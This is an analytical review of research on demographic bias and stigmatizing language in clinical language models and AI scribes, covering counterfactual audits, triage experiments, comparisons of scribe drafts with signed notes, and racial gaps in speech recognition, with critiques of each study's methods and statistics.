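In the pain audit, changing the patient's identity altered an answer only slightly more often than asking the same question again. The median excess was half a percentage point and the largest was 4.2 points. The paper also describes work by Bellibatlu and colleagues, who repeated identical prompts to a clinical AI agent. Its decisions on intensive care changed in 2.2% of repeats, while its decisions on whether to be cautious with controlled drugs changed in 17.9%. If changing the patient's identity flipped 15% of decisions, that could be strong evidence of bias for intensive care but no evidence of bias for controlled drugs.

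Using names to signal identity can also mislead. When only a name indicated the patient's identity, Gemma 3 seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's. The researchers had used two names for each group, and nearly all of the gap came from one White man's name, Greg Baker. The other, Todd Walsh, got much the same ratings as the names in other groups. If Greg Baker had been the only White man's name tested, the audit might have reported the effect of one name as racial bias.

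Explicit labels have the opposite problem, because they make the patient's race conspicuous. Developers train models to be careful with race and gender, so a model may respond carefully when a case opens with "a Black woman" but not when an address, an insurance plan or a way of speaking suggests the same thing. The pain audit's review cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed the size and direction of the apparent bias.

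### More care, less care or no difference

The results for Black patients differ between studies. GPT-4 recommended fewer scans for them, the nine models that Omar and colleagues tested were slightly more likely to classify their cases as urgent, and the pain audit found almost no difference.

Improvements between model generations might explain some of this. The pain audit's review notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients' pain differently depending on their race and gender, while a later study of GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases found no such effect. Its authors suggest that training models to behave well has removed the most direct form of the bias.

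In Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *All Too Human* (2024), however, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro both rated Black patients' pain lower than White patients', as human trainees did. GPT-4 and Gemini models produced opposite results in studies published in the same year, so the cases and questions must matter too. GPT-4 also endorsed fewer false beliefs about race than the trainees (9% against 12%) but still underrated Black patients' pain, so correcting what a model states about race may not be enough to correct its judgments.

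The audits also measured different decisions, and a model could rate a patient as urgent but order fewer scans. Even for one decision on the same cases, the direction of the difference between groups can depend on the model, as it did in triage. Some comparisons found no significant difference, including a study by Ito and colleagues of GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy by race, which is listed in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*. The evidence does not support a general claim that language models give marginalised patients either less or more care.

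### When extra care is a harm

Giving one patient less care than another with the same need is clearly harmful. Extra care is harder to judge, and it helps to ask what fact the patient's identity label stands in for. A doctor may reasonably admit a homeless man with pneumonia whom she would otherwise send home, because he has nowhere to recover. Being gay has no such bearing on whether a patient with a broken wrist needs a psychiatric assessment. Even if depression is more common in a patient's group, a doctor can ask the patient a question or two before ordering an assessment.

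Some of the extra care that models recommend might correct for undertreatment by clinicians. In one emergency department study that the pain audit cites, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid although their pain scores were similar. A model that recommended opioids slightly more often for women could offset this difference. But it would also do so when the doctor had already judged a woman's pain correctly, exposing her to more of an addictive drug than she needed. To avoid this, a model would have to detect when clinicians were underrating a patient's pain, and none of these experiments tested that.

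An auditor who compares counterfactual pairs also assumes that a recorded fact is equally reliable for every patient, but pulse oximeter readings of blood oxygen are not. A model that treated the same reading as more worrying in a darker-skinned patient could be right, because the patient's true oxygen level may be lower, but the auditor would count the difference as a flip. An accurate measurement would be a better remedy, but a model used in triage has only the recorded reading.

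Unneeded care can also do harm. A CT scan exposes the patient to radiation and may reveal harmless abnormalities that lead to more tests. A hospital stay can lead to an infection, a large bill and lost wages. A needless psychiatric assessment may leave an entry in the record that biases later clinicians against the patient. Moving one patient up the queue also makes someone else wait longer.

Models seem prone to recommending too much care even before the patient's description is changed. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on whether patients could look after themselves, should see a clinician or needed a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The researchers then swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the description more emotional or more hesitant.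 In cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points and a Qwen model's by 13, while the physicians' rose slightly. These averages combine the gender and tone changes, so they do not measure gender bias alone.

None of these audits measured how a model's recommendation affected a real patient. Young and Matthews checked their models against real admissions, but the hospital had made those decisions years earlier, without the models' advice. The effect of a tilt like DeepSeek's would depend on how often nurses followed the recommendation and how long the extra wait was. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes plans to follow the nine-model study with simulations of longer clinical conversations and with hospital pilots to measure the models' effect in practice.

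## Experiments that change the wording of the note

A patient's record contains earlier clinicians' opinions as well as the patient's race and gender. A model could ignore race and gender and still give worse advice because an earlier note contains the words "noncompliant" and "insists". Researchers can test whether such words affect a model's output by changing the note's wording while keeping the patient the same.

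### One patient, two notes

Huang, Zhou and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind at Johns Hopkins University, reported in *Artificial Intolerance* (2026). Two clinical experts on the team wrote a neutral note about an invented patient for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain that no scan or blood test can confirm. The team chose conditions that attract different prejudices. Staff may suspect sickle cell patients of seeking drugs, blame people with obesity or cirrhosis for their illness, and doubt that fibromyalgia pain is real.

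The researchers then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences in each note with stigmatizing versions, seven for each of three types of language. These examples come from the sickle cell note, in which "ED" means emergency department.

| Type of language | Neutral note | Stigmatizing note |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the patient's account | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
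| Blame for not following treatment | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
| Maligning, or insulting and stereotyping | "has about 8–10 pain crises per year" | "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" |

Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same. Each note had 15 versions: one neutral, nine with one, four or seven phrases of a single type, and five with between one and 21 phrases of mixed types. The researchers also varied the patient's name, age, gender and race to make 128 variants of each version. Because all the sickle cell patients were Black, they varied those patients' sexual orientation instead of race, by changing the partner mentioned in the note. This gave 15 × 128 = 1,920 prompts per condition, or 69,120 across four conditions and nine models.

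The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, Meta's LLaMA 4 and five Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5, Qwen-3.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.0).

### Scoring treatment and attitudes

For each note, the model chose one of four actions. The least responsive action scored 0, the two intermediate ones scored 50 each, and the most comprehensive scored 100.

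| Condition | 0 points | 50 points each | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | Ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller | Morphine 4 mg, or hydromorphone 1 mg | Hydromorphone 4 mg |
| Obesity with knee pain | Continue the current plan | MRI scan, or referral to a surgeon | Both |
| Cirrhosis | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also admit to remove excess fluid, or refer for transplant assessment | Both |
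| Fibromyalgia | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also offer the drug pregabalin, or complete forms for changes at work | Both |

The effect of the wording is the difference between two averages:

change = average score with stigmatizing language − average score with the neutral note

Suppose a model recommends 4 mg of hydromorphone for all 128 variants of the neutral sickle cell note, which gives an average of 100. If it recommends 1 mg for half of the variants with stigmatizing language, their average is 75 and the change is −25.

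The models also completed a ten-item questionnaire about their attitude to the patient. Its items include how much the respondent likes the patient and how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort. A higher total score means a more positive attitude.

### What the wording changed

All nine models tended to recommend less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence produced a statistically significant shift in both treatment and attitudes, and the shift grew as the researchers added more. Some models' treatment decisions stayed fairly stable for some conditions, but attitude scores fell for every model in every condition.

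Doubt lowered the treatment scores most. Blame had the largest effect on attitudes, followed closely by maligning language.

Treatment scores fell most for fibromyalgia and least for sickle cell disease, but attitude scores fell most for sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues suggest that models have little objective evidence to counter doubt in fibromyalgia, while standard pain protocols may partly protect treatment decisions in sickle cell disease. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment used only one underlying case per condition and a different question for each, so it cannot separate the effect of the illness from the effect of how the researchers wrote the case.

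A model's attitude score also predicted its decisions poorly. Treatment scores changed least for GLM and most for Qwen and DeepSeek, while attitude scores fell least for Claude and most for Gemini. A hospital that chose a model for its sympathetic tone might therefore not get the one with the most consistent advice.

The wording affected both outcomes far more than the patient's name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation did. Huang and colleagues conclude that the main source of unequal care from AI is shifting from explicit demographic prejudice to the language of the record. Their comparison is biased towards that conclusion, because changing the patient's identity alters a few words, while the most heavily altered version of the stigmatizing note has 21 changes. It would be fairer to compare the effect of one stigmatizing phrase with that of one change of race.

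Even if wording matters more, race may still affect the advice indirectly, because clinicians in several health systems write doubting or negative language more often about Black patients.

### Did only the tone change?

Huang and colleagues attribute the shifts entirely to subjective wording, but some of their replacements also changed the information about the patient. In the neutral sickle cell note, the man had trouble getting to an appointment after he moved house. In the stigmatizing version he "no-showed", and the note no longer connects the missed appointment with the move. The neutral version describes him as distressed, and the stigmatizing version adds that he has been swearing at a nurse. In the fibromyalgia case, the patient hopes medication will help him exercise in the neutral note but refuses to exercise without it in the stigmatizing one.

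A model might reasonably use some of this information. Doctors assessing someone for a liver transplant need to know whether the patient can keep to a difficult treatment plan, and a patient who cannot reach the pharmacy needs different help from one who won't take the tablets. Leaving out the patient's reason is part of what makes blaming language harmful, so the experiment still tests something that happens in real records, although it tests tone and missing information together.

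Doubt affected treatment more than blame did, which is the best evidence that tone matters by itself. Many of the doubt phrases change almost no facts. For example, a man has given the same account whether the note says he "claims" his knee has not improved or simply says it has not improved. If models were responding only to missing facts, blame should have had the larger effect.

### Is more treatment better?

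The scoring rates the most comprehensive option as best, but a careful doctor could disagree. The sickle cell patient already takes 200 mg of OxyContin, a long-acting opioid, every day, so he may well need a large dose. But he is asleep, though easy to wake, when the second part of the note begins. A doctor who gave 1 mg of hydromorphone and checked again soon after would score only 50. In the knee case, a doctor who thought the scan unnecessary and continued with physiotherapy would score 0.

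A lower score therefore doesn't always mean worse care. But when the facts are the same, the inconsistency is still a fault, because the right dose for this man doesn't depend on whether his doctor wrote "has" or "insists".

The attitude scores are harder to interpret. The questionnaire measures how clinicians feel about sickle cell patients in severe pain, and it includes an item on whether the respondent could imagine being friends with the patient. Huang and colleagues take the falling scores as a sign that the model's internal representation of the patient has deteriorated, but they did not examine the models' internal calculations, and a simpler explanation fits. They told the model that it was a clinician and gave it a hostile note, so a low score may be a good prediction of how the note's writer would answer. Other items cover whether the patient is likely to ignore advice or misuse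 drugs, and the stigmatizing note contains apparent evidence for both.

### Settings and sample

In the main test, the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could and set it to the minimum for Gemini, Claude and MiniMax. A hospital tool that allowed more reasoning might be less sensitive to wording. The researchers also set the models to choose the most likely next word, but some random variation can remain. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions on identical prompts. Random variation could explain a small shift in one model, but it is unlikely to explain why nine models shifted in the same direction, and shifted further as stigmatizing phrases were added.

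The small number of cases is a bigger limitation than the noise. The 128 variants of each note are near-copies of a single case, so the experiment's thousands of prompts cover only four patients. The experiment shows convincingly that wording can change a model's advice, but not how often it does so in ordinary records, which are longer and mix neutral and stigmatizing passages by different writers.

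### Two attempted repairs

Huang and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the effect, using the most affected model for each condition. First, they raised the model's reasoning effort to a high or maximum setting. This made the treatment shift smaller but did not remove it, and scores still fell as the number of stigmatizing phrases rose. The benefit was smaller with the most heavily altered notes, where it almost vanished for Gemini on the cirrhosis case.

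In the second repair, the model first rewrote the note in neutral language, then made its decision from the rewritten note. The rewriting prompt defined doubt, blame and maligning, and required the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. This repair worked less well than extra reasoning, and neither improved the attitude scores much.

The researchers' explanation is that models cannot reliably recognise stigmatizing language even though it influences them. Other work on detection partly supports this. George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased?* (2026) reports that the smallest model in one study correctly identified 99.7% of neutral language but only 2% of stigmatizing language. The largest model identified 94% of stigmatizing language but only 47% of neutral language. A model that mistakes so much neutral language for stigmatizing language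 would tend to rewrite too much, which could blur clinical details.

Poor detection is probably only part of the explanation. The rewriting prompt prohibited adding information, so even a perfect rewrite could not restore a reason that the stigmatizing note had left out. The model could change "no-showed" to "did not attend", but it could not safely infer that the patient had trouble getting there. It would then be deciding from a politer note that still lacked the explanation in the original neutral version. If so, a better detector would help only with phrases where tone is the sole problem.

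Poor detection of stigmatizing language looks fixable. Huang and colleagues gave their models definitions but no sample phrases, and George Mason University reports that a single example improved accuracy in every model tested. Training helps more. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* reports that a small Llama model trained on labelled intensive care notes correctly classified 97.2% of unseen notes and 97.9% of notes from a different health system. Huang and colleagues had the same model rewrite the note and make the decision because they consider a separate filter largely impractical in hospitals. That seems too pessimistic, since a model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers can detect the language.

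### A test with real emergency patients

An experiment with invented notes cannot show which recommendation would have been right. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas dealt with this by using patients whose later condition they already knew. Their study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the method, which used records from the emergency departments of Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts:

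1. Pair two patients who seemed about equally ill when they arrived, one of whom later deteriorated.
2. Give a model neutral summaries of both and ask which patient should have priority.
3. Add one detail to the summary of the patient who deteriorated, such as a history of psychiatric emergencies.
4. Ask again. If the model now prefers the other patient, count the change as harmful.

With neutral summaries, all three open-source models picked the patient who later deteriorated at rates well above chance. Because the patients' later condition is known, researchers can tell which answer is correct when a model's choice flips. In an ordinary counterfactual pair, a flip shows only that the model is inconsistent. The design also does not assume that more care is always better, since putting one patient first makes the other wait.

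Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that the researchers ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful changes in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* lists homelessness, age and substance use among the other details that led to harmful changes. Race, language and insurance status did not have a consistent harmful effect.

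The finding on homelessness seems to conflict with the nine-model study by Omar and colleagues, in which the label "unhoused" slightly raised the urgency score. A difference between the two tasks could explain this. A model can call every patient urgent when it judges them one at a time, but it has to give one patient lower priority when it chooses between two.

### How harmful were the changes?

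Some of the harmful changes may be random. If a model starts with the right answer for 70 of 100 pairs and 10% of its answers change at random, it will lose seven right answers and gain three. An auditor who counted only the losses would find harm in 7% of pairs, not far below the largest reported figures of 9.4% and 9.5%. But random changes should have been about as common when the researchers added race or insurance status, and those details had no consistent harmful effect. Random changes are therefore unlikely to explain the results for frequent visitors and psychiatric patients.

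A second difficulty is that the labels may help predict which patients will deteriorate. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients with the same initial severity, a model that gave them slightly lower priority would be right on average. The experiment would still record harm, because the researchers attached the label to a patient who did deteriorate. Their result shows that the label can lead a model to pass over a patient who needs care first. To find out whether using the label makes triage worse overall, researchers would have to compare real frequent visitors with other patients and count how often the model gave patients too low or too high a priority.

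The study also compared neutral and stigmatizing descriptions of similar histories. Alexander reports that the stigmatizing version worsened results more than the neutral one in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This comparison is less prone to random error because both versions add a detail, but the published examples differ in more than wording. One example compares "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A patient who injected heroin today has a more immediate risk of overdose and infection than one on stable treatment, so if anything the second description should raise the patient's priority.

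The other example contrasts "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with a plain count, "17 visits in the past 12 months". Huang and colleagues had used a count, eight to ten pain crises a year, as the neutral alternative to "in our ED frequently". Researchers appear to disagree about whether a number can be stigmatizing. The answer affects what a hospital should do, because it can tell staff to stop writing "claims" but can hardly tell them to stop recording how often a patient comes in.

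Certain facts about a patient's history can lower a model's estimate of urgency, and blunt wording may make this worse. The evidence supports this conclusion better than Jarrett's slightly narrower statement to UT Southwestern that "Wording matters". The size of the effect varied considerably between models. The experiment also involved choices between two patients from academic hospitals, whereas a triage nurse has to prioritize among many patients.

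### From one note to the next

Together, these experiments suggest how a single phrase could keep affecting a patient's care. The man who stopped his blood pressure tablets because they made him dizzy has "noncompliant with medication" in his record. At his next visit, a decision support tool processes the record and recommends counselling him to take his tablets, although he needs a different drug. His doctor agrees, and a drafting tool writes "history of noncompliance, counselled on adherence" in the new note. His record now contains two entries about noncompliance for the next tool to process.

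Researchers have measured some parts of this loop much better than others.

| Link in the loop | What researchers have measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician writes a stigmatizing phrase | How often this happens in millions of real notes, by patient group | Whether the phrase was fair to the patient |
| The phrase spreads through the record | How much text clinicians copy in general | How often they copy stigmatizing phrases |
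| The phrase changes a model's advice | Shifts in invented cases (Huang and colleagues) and in choices between real patients (UT Southwestern) | The effect of a tool in daily use |
| The model writes stigmatizing language itself | Wording in models' reasoning about real clinical data (Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026)) | Wording in finished notes |
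| A clinician signs the note, and another model uses it | Nothing in these experiments | A phrase followed through a full round |

In a preprint summarised by Yesil Science, Yang and colleagues tested 107 models on 35 clinical tasks and searched the models' own reasoning for judgmental or stereotyping terms. They found at least one such term in 84% of the 3,745 combinations of model and task, although the reported rates for broad groups of models were only around 2%. In 19.8% of the combinations, the models amplified the stigmatizing language in the source notes.

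Reasoning models had a higher rate than other models (2.35% against 1.70%), although extra reasoning made the advice in Huang and colleagues' experiment less sensitive to wording. These findings are compatible because the first concerns the words a model writes and the second concerns its decisions. They suggest that a hospital that uses more reasoning to make decisions less sensitive to wording should also check the text, especially if clinicians can read the reasoning or a tool copies parts of it into the chart.

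Yang and colleagues also found that suitable instructions could reduce stigmatizing terms by up to 92% without making the models less accurate. This is a much better result than Huang and colleagues got from rewriting, but the task was easier. A model can avoid writing "noncompliant" and still recommend less care because the word was in the record.

The loop can continue without any amplification. Suppose that 8 of every 100 patient files contain a stigmatizing phrase, and that models keep it in 90% of the new notes they draft for those patients and add one to 1% of the notes for other patients. About 8 of every 100 new notes will then contain such a phrase (7.2 + 0.9), and the proportion will stay near that level in later rounds even if clinicians stop writing such phrases. Whether it rises or falls depends on how often models keep old phrases and add new ones. None of these experiments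 measured either rate in notes that a clinician had signed.

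## Observation of AI scribes in working clinics

A clinic that uses an AI scribe can keep both the model's draft of each note and the text the clinician signed. Researchers can compare the two to see which words the model wrote about real patients and which words clinicians removed or added.

### Drafts and signed notes at UC Irvine

In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared AI-drafted note sections with the versions clinicians signed. The notes came from outpatient clinics at the University of California, Irvine, which tried two commercial scribes between late 2023 and mid-2025. Clinicians could insert AI drafts of any of a note's four main sections. The researchers collected 98,331 pairs of drafted and signed sections and excluded 32,034 in which the signed version was empty, leaving 66,297.

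Software then searched both versions for 251 words and phrases, a list compiled from earlier studies of stigmatizing language.

| | AI drafts | Signed sections |
|---|---|---|
| Sections with at least one listed term | 14,207 (21.4%) | 15,910 (24.0%) |
| Total mentions of listed terms | 19,877 | 23,116 |
| Average length | 205 words | 210 words |
| Share with a term: history of present illness | 28.5% | 30.3% |
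| Share with a term: assessment and plan | 18.1% | 21.9% |
| Share with a term: results | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| Share with a term: physical examination | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Clinicians added at least one new listed term to 5,453 sections and removed at least one from 3,307. Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians' editing can add more stigmatizing language to the record than it removes.

### The paired test

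Because every draft has its own signed version, the researchers could count how many sections changed in each direction.

| | Term in signed version | No term in signed version |
|---|---|---|
| Term in draft | 11,836 | 2,371 |
| No term in draft | 4,074 | 48,016 |

They used McNemar's test, which ignores the sections that had a listed term in both versions or in neither. That leaves 6,445 sections that changed. If clinicians were as likely to clear a section of listed terms as to introduce one, about 3,222 sections should have changed in each direction. The simplest form of the test measures the departure from an even split:

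(4,074 − 2,371)² ÷ (4,074 + 2,371) = 450

Any result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The test does not use the figures of 5,453 and 3,307, because they include sections that contained a listed term both before and after editing.

McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Sections edited by the same doctor are not independent, since a doctor who habitually types "patient states" may do so in hundreds of notes. A few such doctors could produce much of the imbalance, and the result would be weak evidence about clinicians elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues plan to check how much individual clinicians differ.

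### What the word list counts

"Control" appeared 6,935 times in the drafts and "believes" 3,440 times. Together they made up 52% of all mentions, and both are usually harmless in a medical note.

| Term | Mentions in drafts | Mentions in signed sections | A harmless use |
|---|---|---|---|
| control | 6,935 | 6,404 | "blood pressure under good control" |
| believes | 3,440 | 3,251 | "believes the rash began on Monday" |
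| failure | 1,507 | 1,663 | "heart failure" |
| declined | 1,222 | 1,639 | "declined a flu vaccine" |
| states | 360 | 1,674 | "states that the pain is worse at night" |
| apparently | 38 at most | 1,148 | "apparently had a scan at another hospital" |

Zhou et al. do not report checking how many of the matches were stigmatizing in context, and they acknowledge that counting individual terms misses the meaning of the sentence. Sun et al. and Beach et al. instead used software that took context into account.

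Researchers also disagree about which words belong on such a list. The Irvine list includes "declined", which Soetan's audit of ClinicalBERT treated as a sign that the patient had made a choice. If a clinician softened "refused" to "declined", the Irvine software would count one listed term as removed and another as added.

The main finding also depends on which words are counted. Total mentions rose by 3,239 between draft and signature, and "states" and "apparently" account for 60% to 75% of that rise, depending on which of the paper's counts is used. Without those two words, mentions rose by about 4%, while the text became 2% longer.

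"States" is a routine way to report what a patient said. "Apparently" is harder to judge, because in "he apparently took his tablets" it expresses doubt about the patient, but a doctor may also use it for something learned second-hand. Some of the other additions look like diagnoses. Clinicians added "failure" to about 444 sections, "uncontrolled" to 333 and "morbid obesity" to 100. This may help explain why the share of sections with a listed term rose more in the assessment and plan than in the history.

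### Which conclusions survive

The share of AI drafts that contain stigmatizing language is probably much lower than a fifth, but the study's published counts are not enough to determine it. In 11,836 sections, a listed term was present both before and after editing. Most of those terms probably needed no correction, so their presence is not evidence that clinicians overlooked a problem.

There is better evidence that clinicians add some judgmental words themselves. They added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times. "Poor historian", "unreliable", "adamant" and "nonadherence" were all among the 30 terms clinicians added most often, and none was among the 30 they removed most often. Clinicians did delete some harsh words, including "drunk" (13 times) and "skeptical" (12 times). All these numbers are small, and even "refused" appeared only 167 times in 66,297 signed sections.

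The excluded pairs make the balance between additions and removals less certain. An empty signed section could mean that the doctor rejected the whole draft, but the study did not count the removal of any stigmatizing phrases in it. If the 32,034 excluded drafts contained listed terms as often as the others did, about 6,900 had at least one, and counting all of these as removals would reverse the result. That would probably overcount removals, since some doctors may have written the same information in another part of the note. Still, the finding that clinicians add more stigmatizing language than they remove applies only to sections they kept.

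The researchers had no recordings or transcripts, so they could not trace a word in a draft to its source. A patient may have said "my sugar is out of control", or the model may have chosen the phrase. They also had no comparison group of notes written without a scribe, so they could not rule out that scribes reduced stigmatizing language at Irvine overall, even though clinicians put some of it back.

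Zhou and colleagues did not compare patients by race, gender, age, insurance or any other characteristic, so their study does not test for stereotyped output. The overall rate of 21.4% could apply equally to all patients, or it could combine a rate of 35% for a group that accounts for a tenth of the sections with about 20% for everybody else. The researchers did not separate the two vendors' products, so the average could also hide a difference between them.

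### How clinicians change expressions of uncertainty

A draft can also mislead by overstating certainty. If a doctor says a patient might have pneumonia and the scribe writes "patient has pneumonia", the next reader may stop looking for another cause. Words that mark uncertainty, such as "likely" and "cannot rule out", are called hedging.

*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same health system, examined 62,811 pairs of drafted and signed sections. It used a list of 536 terms and focused on passages that clinicians had reworded. Clinicians removed 6,990 hedging terms from these passages and added 10,381. The rewording made the text less certain overall in 3,440 sections and more certain in 2,516.

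The researchers interpret this as a tendency towards caution, which fits earlier interviews in which clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine". But the reworded passages also grew longer, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45, so the number of hedging terms per 1,000 words rose only from about 29 to 30. The word list also makes this finding more likely, because 386 of its terms signal uncertainty and only 46 signal certainty, so almost any added text is more likely to contain a term that signals uncertainty.

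The list also includes "or" and "if". Eight of the ten most common substitutions involved one of these words, and a change from "or" to "if" may be unrelated to how sure the doctor was. Clinicians also changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times and to "possible" 20 times, which is clearer evidence.

This study reported results separately for each vendor. In sections where clinicians changed hedging terms, the average shift towards uncertainty was 0.34 for Vendor B and 0.20 for Vendor A, counting each added term of uncertainty as 1. Vendor B's drafts may have sounded too confident more often. But the study did not adjust for the kinds of patients or clinics, and specialties that hedge more may have used Vendor B more.

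Primary care doctors and specialists had almost the same average shift (0.24 and 0.21). Individual specialties varied more. Dermatologists made the largest average shift towards uncertainty (0.49), while endocrinologists shifted towards certainty (−0.26). A specialty needed only 20 eligible sections to be included, so some of these averages may be unreliable.

The software counted both "possible pneumonia" and "possibly took his tablets" as hedging, although the first leaves a diagnosis open and the second casts doubt on the patient's account. Hedging is not in itself a bias, but a difference in hedging between groups could reflect a stereotype, for example if drafts presented anxiety as a settled diagnosis in women and as a possibility in men. This study did not compare groups of patients either.

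### Depression at annual check-ups

Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026), in *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, examined what doctors did as well as what their notes said. They analysed notes from 20,302 annual check-ups at two academic health systems in eastern Massachusetts. They compared the 5,076 notes written with an AI scribe to three groups of similar size: visits with a human scribe, visits with no scribe in the same period, and visits with no scribe a year earlier. They matched patients on age, sex, race and previous diagnosis of depression.

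OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the symptoms described in each note from 0 to 10 in six areas, including "negative valence", which covers emotions such as fear and sadness.

| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period | No scribe, earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average note length, in characters | 13,629 | 16,252 | 7,932 | 7,489 |
| Negative valence score | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| Depression diagnosis recorded | 9% | 12% | 12% | 11% |
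| Antidepressant prescribed | 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Mental health referral | 3% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Any of these three | 14% | 17% | 17% | 16% |

The notes written with an AI scribe described more psychiatric symptoms in all six areas, yet doctors recorded fewer depression diagnoses at those visits. Note length cannot fully explain the higher symptom scores. Longer notes give a model more text in which to find symptoms, but the human scribes' notes were even longer and had lower scores.

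After adjustment for patients' characteristics, visits with an AI scribe had 0.83 times the odds of a diagnosis, prescription or referral compared with visits without a scribe in the same period (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). The difference came mainly from diagnoses. Neither the overall prescription rate nor the referral rate differed significantly, so the evidence that scribe use is associated with different treatment is weaker than it appears from the combined figure.

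The adjustment matters because the groups were imperfectly matched. In the two years before the visit, 17% of the AI-scribe group had a recorded depression diagnosis, compared with 20% of the group without a scribe. Patients with a prior diagnosis had about 21 times the odds of one of the three outcomes, so even a small imbalance could produce much of the unadjusted gap.

Castro and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less active when software takes over documentation, as pilots may lose skill when they rely on autopilot. Alternatively, the doctors who adopted scribes early may already have differed from their colleagues in how they handled depression, but the researchers had no data on individual doctors and could not check.

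These findings are not evidence of stereotyping, because the researchers used race to match patients and adjust the results but did not report whether the gap differed between groups. The study does suggest that hospitals assessing a scribe should measure diagnoses and treatment as well as the text of the notes.

### Unequal speech recognition

An AI scribe can produce worse notes for some patients even if its language model has no stereotypes. If the speech recognition software makes more errors transcribing one group's speech, the model receives a less accurate transcript for that group.

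Researchers usually measure this with the word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with a careful human one and count the wrong words (S), missing words (D) and extra words (I). N is the number of words in the human transcript:

word error rate = 100 × (S + D + I) ÷ N

Suppose the man with the sore knee says of his blood pressure tablets, "I stopped them, they made me dizzy," and the software transcribes "dizzy" as "busy". One of the seven words is wrong, so the error rate is 14%. The rate would be the same if the software had transcribed "them" as "then", but the doctor would still know why he stopped.

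*Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) is the home-visit study that Kuhn cites. The researchers recorded nurses' conversations with patients in New York City and tested four speech recognition systems. They left one system out of the racial comparison because it performed so badly.

| System | Median word error rate, Black patients | Median word error rate, White patients | p-value |
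|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's general system | 50% | 33% | 0.016 |
| Amazon's medical system | 54% | 37% | 0.0012 |
| OpenAI's Whisper | 75% | 72% | 0.66 |

Whisper's gap was the smallest, but it was also much less accurate than the Amazon systems for both groups.

Zolnoori and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to training data with too few Black speakers. In the grammar of African American Vernacular English, a dialect many Black Americans speak, "be" can mark something that happens regularly. If a patient said "I be dizzy in the morning" and the software wrote "I'm dizzy this morning", it would record a recurring symptom as a single episode.

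The researchers recorded 35 Black and White patients but made full human transcripts for only ten, five from each group. The comparison uses 860 utterances, but with so few patients, one person with a faint voice could shift a group's result considerably. Amazon's systems made more errors on the names of medicines and other proper nouns for White patients than for Black patients, although the recordings contained only 21 medical names.

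Larger racial gaps in recognition errors for ordinary speech make the finding more believable. Zolnoori and colleagues cite Koenecke and colleagues, who found that commercial speech recognition systems made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers. But clinical evidence is thin. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a scoping review, cites the same home-care study when it discusses racial equity. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025), which examines speech recognition in Indian languages, notes that earlier clinical studies it reviewed did not investigate demographic sources of error.

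### From an unequal transcript to an unequal note

*Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* infers from Koenecke's results that scribes may produce less accurate notes for some groups. This is plausible, although a language model can correct some transcription errors from context. For example, if a transcript reads "I have a coffee and my just hurts", the model may still write that the patient has a cough and a sore chest.

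In their study of stigmatizing language, Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which scribes' transcripts contained an average of 13.9 errors each, 19.5% of which reached the note. At that rate, the average note would contain about 2.7 transcription errors. A patient whose speech produced 50% more errors would have about four in the note if the model corrected the same share. The gap would be wider if the model corrected a smaller share of that patient's errors because the garbled passages left less context.

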